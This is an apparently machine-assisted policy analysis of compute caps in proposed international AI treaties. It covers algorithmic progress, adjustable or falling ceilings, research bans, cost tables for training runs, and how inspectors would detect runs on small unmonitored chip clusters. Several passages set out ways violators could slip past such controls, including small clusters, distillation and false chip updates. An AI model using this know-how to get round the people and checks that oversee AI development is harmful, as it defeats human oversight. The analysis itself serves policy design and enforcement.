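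The largest gain since then has come from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on tests of science and mathematics. Roughly half of the benefit seems to come from the extra reinforcement learning and the rest from letting the model work longer on each question.

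The gains have continued since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by only 6. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this is due to more efficient post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves threefold a year, but has not explained the estimate.

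A drafter who uses Ho and colleagues' threefold annual rate needs to add post-training gains separately. After two years at that rate and one tenfold gain from a technique like reasoning, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP using today's methods. Ho's tenfold rate already includes post-training gains, so adding them separately would count them twice.

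MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would still let developers use most of the techniques behind the scores of the models in the 2025 analysis. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of those models, and a new model trained at MIRI's cap could use the full 10%. The limit would mainly prevent the much heavier reinforcement learning that some companies have used since.

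Longer inference adds nothing to the training total, so no training cap can limit it. MIRI's Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of the direct approach) argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time, it may need so much compute that only large clusters could run it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

That answer works for some dangers, but Scher cites a study in which language models developed working computer exploits for about $24 each. If a dangerous task costs that little, an attacker doesn't need a large cluster, only a model that can do the task.

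### Whether progress makes a training cap obsolete

These points give critics of compute thresholds a serious objection. If methods improve several-fold a year and developers can add ability after training, a cap on the main training run limits compute that matters less every year. Barnett partly agrees, citing estimates that methods improve 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Barnett says that if progress continues unabated, limits on compute will probably eventually become infeasible, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

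One reply is that a cap would still slow AI down. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, so developers under a cap would need almost two years for a gain that now takes one. But the 0.3 figure could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and at 0.5 the cap would hardly slow progress.

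Another reply is that researchers need compute to find better methods. Barnett (2025) makes this point about experiments, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review that found the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows why with a hypothetical method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of two at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of a thousand at 10^25. Someone who could test it only on small models might reasonably decide it wasn't worth pursuing.

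This probably helps less at a cap of 10^24 FLOP than at a much lower one. The compute limits in MIRI's agreement would let a laboratory run any number of experiments below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage was already obvious at less than a ten-thousandth of that. Patel and Han also relay a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find better training data by testing which collections of text work best.

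The objection holds for a cap whose level never changes, but a cap with a good way to lower it, or to slow the research that undermines it, could last much longer.

### A ceiling that falls over time

The simplest way to offset algorithmic progress is to lower the cap at regular intervals. In a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the coming years to compensate for more efficient algorithms, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The article did not include a starting figure or a rate of reduction.

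If the treaty sets out the reductions in advance, no government has to win a new vote each time the cap falls, and developers know years ahead what they will be allowed to do. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a cap that is also predictable but rises about 1.6-fold a year. If methods improved threefold a year, effective compute would still grow almost fivefold a year under that cap.

A fixed schedule works only if its drafters correctly guess how fast methods will improve. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year while methods improve tenfold. After five years, developers could train models that would take about 400 times the original cap with the original methods. If the cap instead fell tenfold a year while methods improved threefold, it would be down to 10^19 FLOP after five years, the size of Patel and Han's largest experiments. The best legal model would then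 be far weaker than the best one the original cap allowed at the start.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small improvements with an occasional large jump, and whoever sets the schedule can't predict the next advance comparable to the transformer or reasoning models. The schedule has to leave enough margin for at least one such jump, or someone must have the power to lower the cap ahead of schedule.

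### An agency that can lower or raise the cap

Aguirre would let governments lower or raise the cap as they learn more, and an earlier version of his plan had an international agency negotiate it. An agency can respond to an unexpected jump. It can also raise the cap if researchers learn to control more capable systems, which matters to anyone who sees the cap as temporary.

To do this well, the agency needs to know how much compute each new model took and what the model can do. It also needs to tell real progress from noise. Scher's early calculations gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because a couple of models in the database had wrong compute estimates. In an example from Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and took about a fifth as much compute. Extrapolating that to a full year gives an absurd rate of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

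These cases are a reason for caution about the automatic rule that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, in which a panel cuts the cap in proportion whenever a new model matches an older one using less compute. One bad estimate could reduce the cap to almost nothing. A developer might also get a high score by training specifically for the tests or by distilling a larger model, and neither would mean that others could train more capable models with the same compute. The agency should probably wait for similar results from several models by different developers before lowering the cap.

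But waiting has drawbacks too. Using simulated data, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that analysts could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but the method also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. An agency would then have to investigate, decide and give developers notice. If each cap had to last up to 18 months and methods improved tenfold a year, the agency would have to set it at about 1/32 of the level it wanted to hold.

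Lowering the cap also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. If a company finds a much better method and uses it to train a dangerous model below the current cap, the agency learns about the method only from the finished model, too late to prevent its training.

Political pressure is likely to push the number up. Companies that could profit from larger models will keep asking for an increase, and each year without a disaster will help their case, as it seems to have helped move Aguirre's figure. One way to resist this would be to combine the two approaches, so that the cap falls on a schedule unless the agency finds good evidence for a different number. If there were no agreement, the cap would then keep falling, whereas under an ordinary review it would stay the same while methods improved.

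Aguirre would also enforce caps through security features built into AI chips. If those features contained the number, the agency would need a secure way to update chips worldwide, and an attacker who learned to send a false update could raise the cap.

### Holding the cap steady by limiting research

MIRI tries to prevent the cap from loosening, mainly through a list of approved algorithms and a ban on research into better methods. Its treaty text also lets a technical secretariat modify the thresholds.

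Even a research ban that some people evaded could help a lot. If it cut algorithmic progress from tenfold to 1.5-fold a year, training runs capped at 10^24 FLOP would take 17 years, instead of three, to match what 10^27 FLOP can achieve now. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Patel and Han's results point to a weakness in the list of approved methods. If most of the gain comes from better training text, a developer could improve its models every year using only approved algorithms. MIRI's treaty text requires supervised access to the training data, and MIRI says its agreement would limit improvements in data quality to some extent. But inspectors would find it hard to say which work on data counts as forbidden research, because it includes both routine tasks, such as removing duplicate web pages, and decisions about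 which pages to keep, which can be a real advance.

Distillation is a similar problem, because developers used it before the agreement and it would presumably be on the list. A company could use an old model above the cap to teach a new one without discovering anything new, so Aguirre's rule of counting the teacher's compute would prevent this more reliably than a ban on research.

Barnett describes several ways the ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that won't let inspectors into military data centres may be just as unwilling to show them classified research, and even a government with no secret programme would have to convince its rivals that it had none. But so few people can currently advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them in secret.

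That advantage disappears once AI systems can do the research. MIRI would then have to extend its controls to inference or go back to lowering the cap as methods improved.

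## Checking the number against detection, cost and ordinary use

Before setting the cap, a drafter needs to know whether inspectors would notice a run that exceeded it, what such a run would cost, and who might exceed it by accident. The drafter can estimate all three from the speed and price of chips.

### How long 16 chips would take

MIRI would leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100s unmonitored, so its training cap has to be high enough that 16 H100s can't easily reach it. MIRI says 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and that a training run that long would be unprecedented and might attract attention.

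MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the combined speed of the 16 chips as 15,840 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the cap by that speed gives:

10^24 / (1.584 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

MIRI calculated its figure by assuming that the chips run at their full theoretical speed, day and night, for two years. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the same run would take about five years, so this simplification understates MIRI's case.

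| Training run | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 50 years |

These times are for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut the five years to two and a half.

Today, hardly anyone would start a five-year training run, because its methods would be badly out of date by the end. MIRI's proposed ban on research would weaken this deterrent. If the ban worked, methods would change very little in five years, so a slow run would be at less of a disadvantage.

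The table also shows that the chip limit and the training cap have to be chosen together. A cap of 10^24 FLOP fits a limit of 16 chips fairly well, but 10^23 does not, since unmonitored chips could reach it in six months. MIRI's separate limit on post-training is 10^23 FLOP, so it already has this problem. If governments lowered the main cap tenfold to make up for better algorithms, they would have to cut the chip limit to one or two H100s so that unmonitored chips would still need five years to reach the cap.

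MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. In April 2026 it added a memory test to its definition of a monitored cluster, so a group of chips can now qualify by its total memory as well as by its speed.

### What it costs to reach each cap

We can check MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for a run at 10^24 FLOP by multiplying the number of chip-hours by the price per chip-hour.

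An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices per chip-hour, $2.74 in one index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised listings. At those prices, the run would cost $1.9 million to $2.5 million, about twice MIRI's figure.

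MIRI's estimate of $1 million is still reasonable. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Clark worked out similar costs, using 8-bit arithmetic and a price of $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for bugs, cluster problems and other mishaps, and got about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would cost almost exactly what MIRI estimated. With 16-bit arithmetic, October's prices and the same allowance for mishaps, it would cost nearly $3 million.

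The next table uses 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, with no allowance for mishaps. It also shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish in 90 days and the power they would draw at 700 watts each, excluding cooling.

| Training run | H100s for a 90-day run | Power for the chips | Rent at $2.74 an hour | Rent at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.23 megawatts | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
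| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 2.3 megawatts | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 23 megawatts | $190 million | $250 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 230 megawatts | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

The bottom row is only a rough estimate, because renting 325,000 H100s would push up the going rate. The table also leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which can add a great deal to the cost of a new model. But a violator copying published methods would need fewer experiments, so the rent alone is probably the better guide to what a violation would cost.

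Prices have also changed a lot this year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rents had risen 40%. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Swings of this size hardly matter when comparing caps that differ by factors of ten.

Cost matters to a drafter mainly because it determines how many people and organizations could break the rule. A few companies and governments can spend $2 billion on a training run, while thousands of companies and quite a few individuals could spend $2 million.

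### Whether a higher cap is easier to police

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to police than one of 10^24. To exceed it in 90 days, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips and as much electricity as nearly 200,000 American homes. Somebody would notice the building, the power contract or the chip order. Exceeding a cap of 10^24 in the same time would take a few hundred chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building and use about as much power as 200 homes.

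MIRI makes the same comparison, using 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP against 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24 FLOP. It accepts that this favours higher thresholds but says it gave the point little weight. Because the dangerous level is unknown, a cap high enough to enforce easily may still permit dangerous training.

Another argument for MIRI's position is that ease of detection is not much of a reason to raise the cap. Suppose the dangerous level is really 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who wants to build a dangerous model then needs tens of thousands of chips, and inspectors are equally likely to find them whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^26. The lower cap also bans many smaller runs that inspectors may miss, but a cap of 10^26 would allow those runs anyway.

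The argument is weaker for a treaty between rivals. If the United States suspects that China is training models at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and can't find out, it may start doing the same, and the treaty could collapse over models that were never dangerous. A government deciding whether to sign will want to know how often the other side could cheat without being caught, and a lower cap makes undetected cheating easier.

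Lower caps also require closer monitoring of data centres that inspectors already know about. Large sites could keep running existing models for customers, and one as fast as Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two months, 10^26 in six days and 10^24 in an hour and a half. Inspectors who visited every month would have a good chance of finding the longest of these runs in progress. To catch the shortest, they would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously and could distinguish training from ordinary use.

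A lower cap also means more lawful runs to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP that summer, so more than 200 fell between the two levels. Under MIRI's rules, American and Chinese inspectors would have had to approve all of those, as well as every model between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. A drafter who wants a low cap should probably estimate how many inspectors it would need before negotiations start.

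The limits of detection therefore set a rough floor for the cap at about 10^24 FLOP. Enforcing a lower cap starts to depend on finding groups of chips that MIRI doubts anyone can find. Above that floor, a higher cap is easier to police but leaves a smaller safety margin, so a drafter has to weigh the two.

### Who would be caught by accident

Hobbyists could not realistically reach any of the proposed caps. Aguirre calculated in 2024 that a top gaming card, the RTX 4090, would take over 1,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. At the speed he used, 330 trillion FLOP/s, it would actually take about 960 years, or 2,400 at 40% of that speed. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 96 years at full speed. The lower speed in Byrnes's argument, about 80 trillion FLOP/s, leaves out the card's circuits for matrix multiplication.

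MIRI chose to start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP partly to avoid interfering with hobbyists and with computing unrelated to AI. The gaming card would need almost a year at full speed to reach that threshold, or nearly two and a half years at 40% of peak, so MIRI seems right that hobbyists would stay below it.

University researchers, however, could reach 10^22 FLOP in a fairly ordinary project. Renting that much compute costs about $19,000 at October's transaction price. A doctoral student using a single eight-chip H100 server at 40% of peak could do it in a little over five weeks. The student is unlikely to reach that level by accident, but would need permission from two governments for the project.

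Many scientific uses of AI need much less compute. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or a fiftieth of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

Aguirre thought the industries outside AI most likely to be affected were cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing, though he considered both problems solvable. The largest scientific supercomputers perform more than 10^18 operations a second, so a climate or physics simulation can pass 10^22 in under three hours and 10^24 in 12 days. A training cap wouldn't forbid these simulations, because they don't train a model, but anyone monitoring the chips from outside would see a very large computation and have to find out what it was. The law needs to say that the cap covers only AI training, and inspectors need some way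 to confirm that a laboratory is running a simulation rather than training a model.

### Which developers a cap would stop

The effect on companies depends much more on the number. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 models from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Epoch found another 22 models that were probably below that threshold but may have reached it. The list dates from mid-2025, so the current totals must be higher.

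Three of the 12 developers, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection, are on the list solely for models only just over the threshold, which Epoch puts at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 1.2 × 10^25 would have allowed all of these models, and the extra 20% seems very unlikely to have made anyone less safe. Inflection said its second model on the list used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch assumed at least 10^25 because the model beat its predecessor on a range of tests. If Epoch's figure had decided whether the model was legal, Inflection would certainly have contested it.

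Lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would have constrained at least two more important developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose best-documented models from 2024 and early 2025 took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^25 would have left these two companies, among China's best-known AI developers, free to train new models as large as those they were already training, while stopping most of the leading American developers from doing so. American negotiators might therefore find the stricter cap easier to defend at home.

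At the other end of the range, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any model on the list, and one of 10^26 would have stopped only two of those with a compute estimate, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. But Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and on how many companies stay near the frontier. By 2030 its central projection is 235, with a low scenario of 61 and a high one of 528. These projections cover only "notable" models, such as record-setting or widely cited ones, and count a base model and its later versions as one. So a cap of 10^26 that looks lenient when drafted could be preventing hundreds of models a few years later.

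### Ten years of cheaper chips

All these answers change as computing gets cheaper. Aguirre cites a study that found that the same performance cost about 30% less each year. At that rate, the same run would cost about a thirty-fifth as much after ten years (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028).

The 30% figure may be too optimistic for the next few years. If H100 rents had fallen at that rate from the $2 an hour that Clark assumed in early 2024, they would have been about 80 cents by October 2026, less than a third of the actual price. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so a higher rent doesn't necessarily mean a higher price per operation, but these figures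 show little sign of a steady fall. The table therefore includes a slower rate of 15% a year.

| Training run | Rent in October 2026 | After ten years at 15% less a year | After ten years at 30% less a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $19,000 | $3,800 | $540 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.9 million | $380,000 | $54,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | $3.8 million | $540,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | $38 million | $5.4 million |
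| 10^27 FLOP | $1.9 billion | $380 million | $54 million |

At the faster rate, a run at MIRI's cap would cost about as much as a new car, and crossing the 10^22 monitoring threshold would cost less than many people spend on a phone. Hobbyists could then easily exceed the threshold, so MIRI's reason for choosing it would no longer hold.

The limit on unmonitored chips would have the same problem. MIRI defines it by computing speed, so chips equivalent to 16 H100s would still need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, however cheap they became. But as prices fell, many more people would own that much computing power. At $30,000 each, 16 H100s cost $480,000 today, and the same speed would cost about $14,000 after ten years at the faster rate. Aguirre expects that a top gaming card could perform 10^16 FLOP/s in about a decade if the trend continues. That is nearly two-thirds of the speed MIRI allows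 without monitoring, so anyone with two such cards would have to register. Aguirre lists this among the drawbacks of his own plan, since the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters and eventually single chips.

A treaty could slow this by controlling chip production, or by requiring makers of consumer cards to limit what the cards can do when connected. Otherwise governments would have to either register gamers or raise the chip limit, and a higher limit would let unmonitored chips reach the training cap sooner.

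As chips get cheaper, governments would have to raise the cap about 35-fold over ten years, at the faster rate, to keep violations as expensive as they are now and so about as easy to notice. But as algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold AI's abilities steady. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is already near the lowest level inspectors could enforce, so governments could lower it very little unless inspectors get much better at finding small groups of chips.
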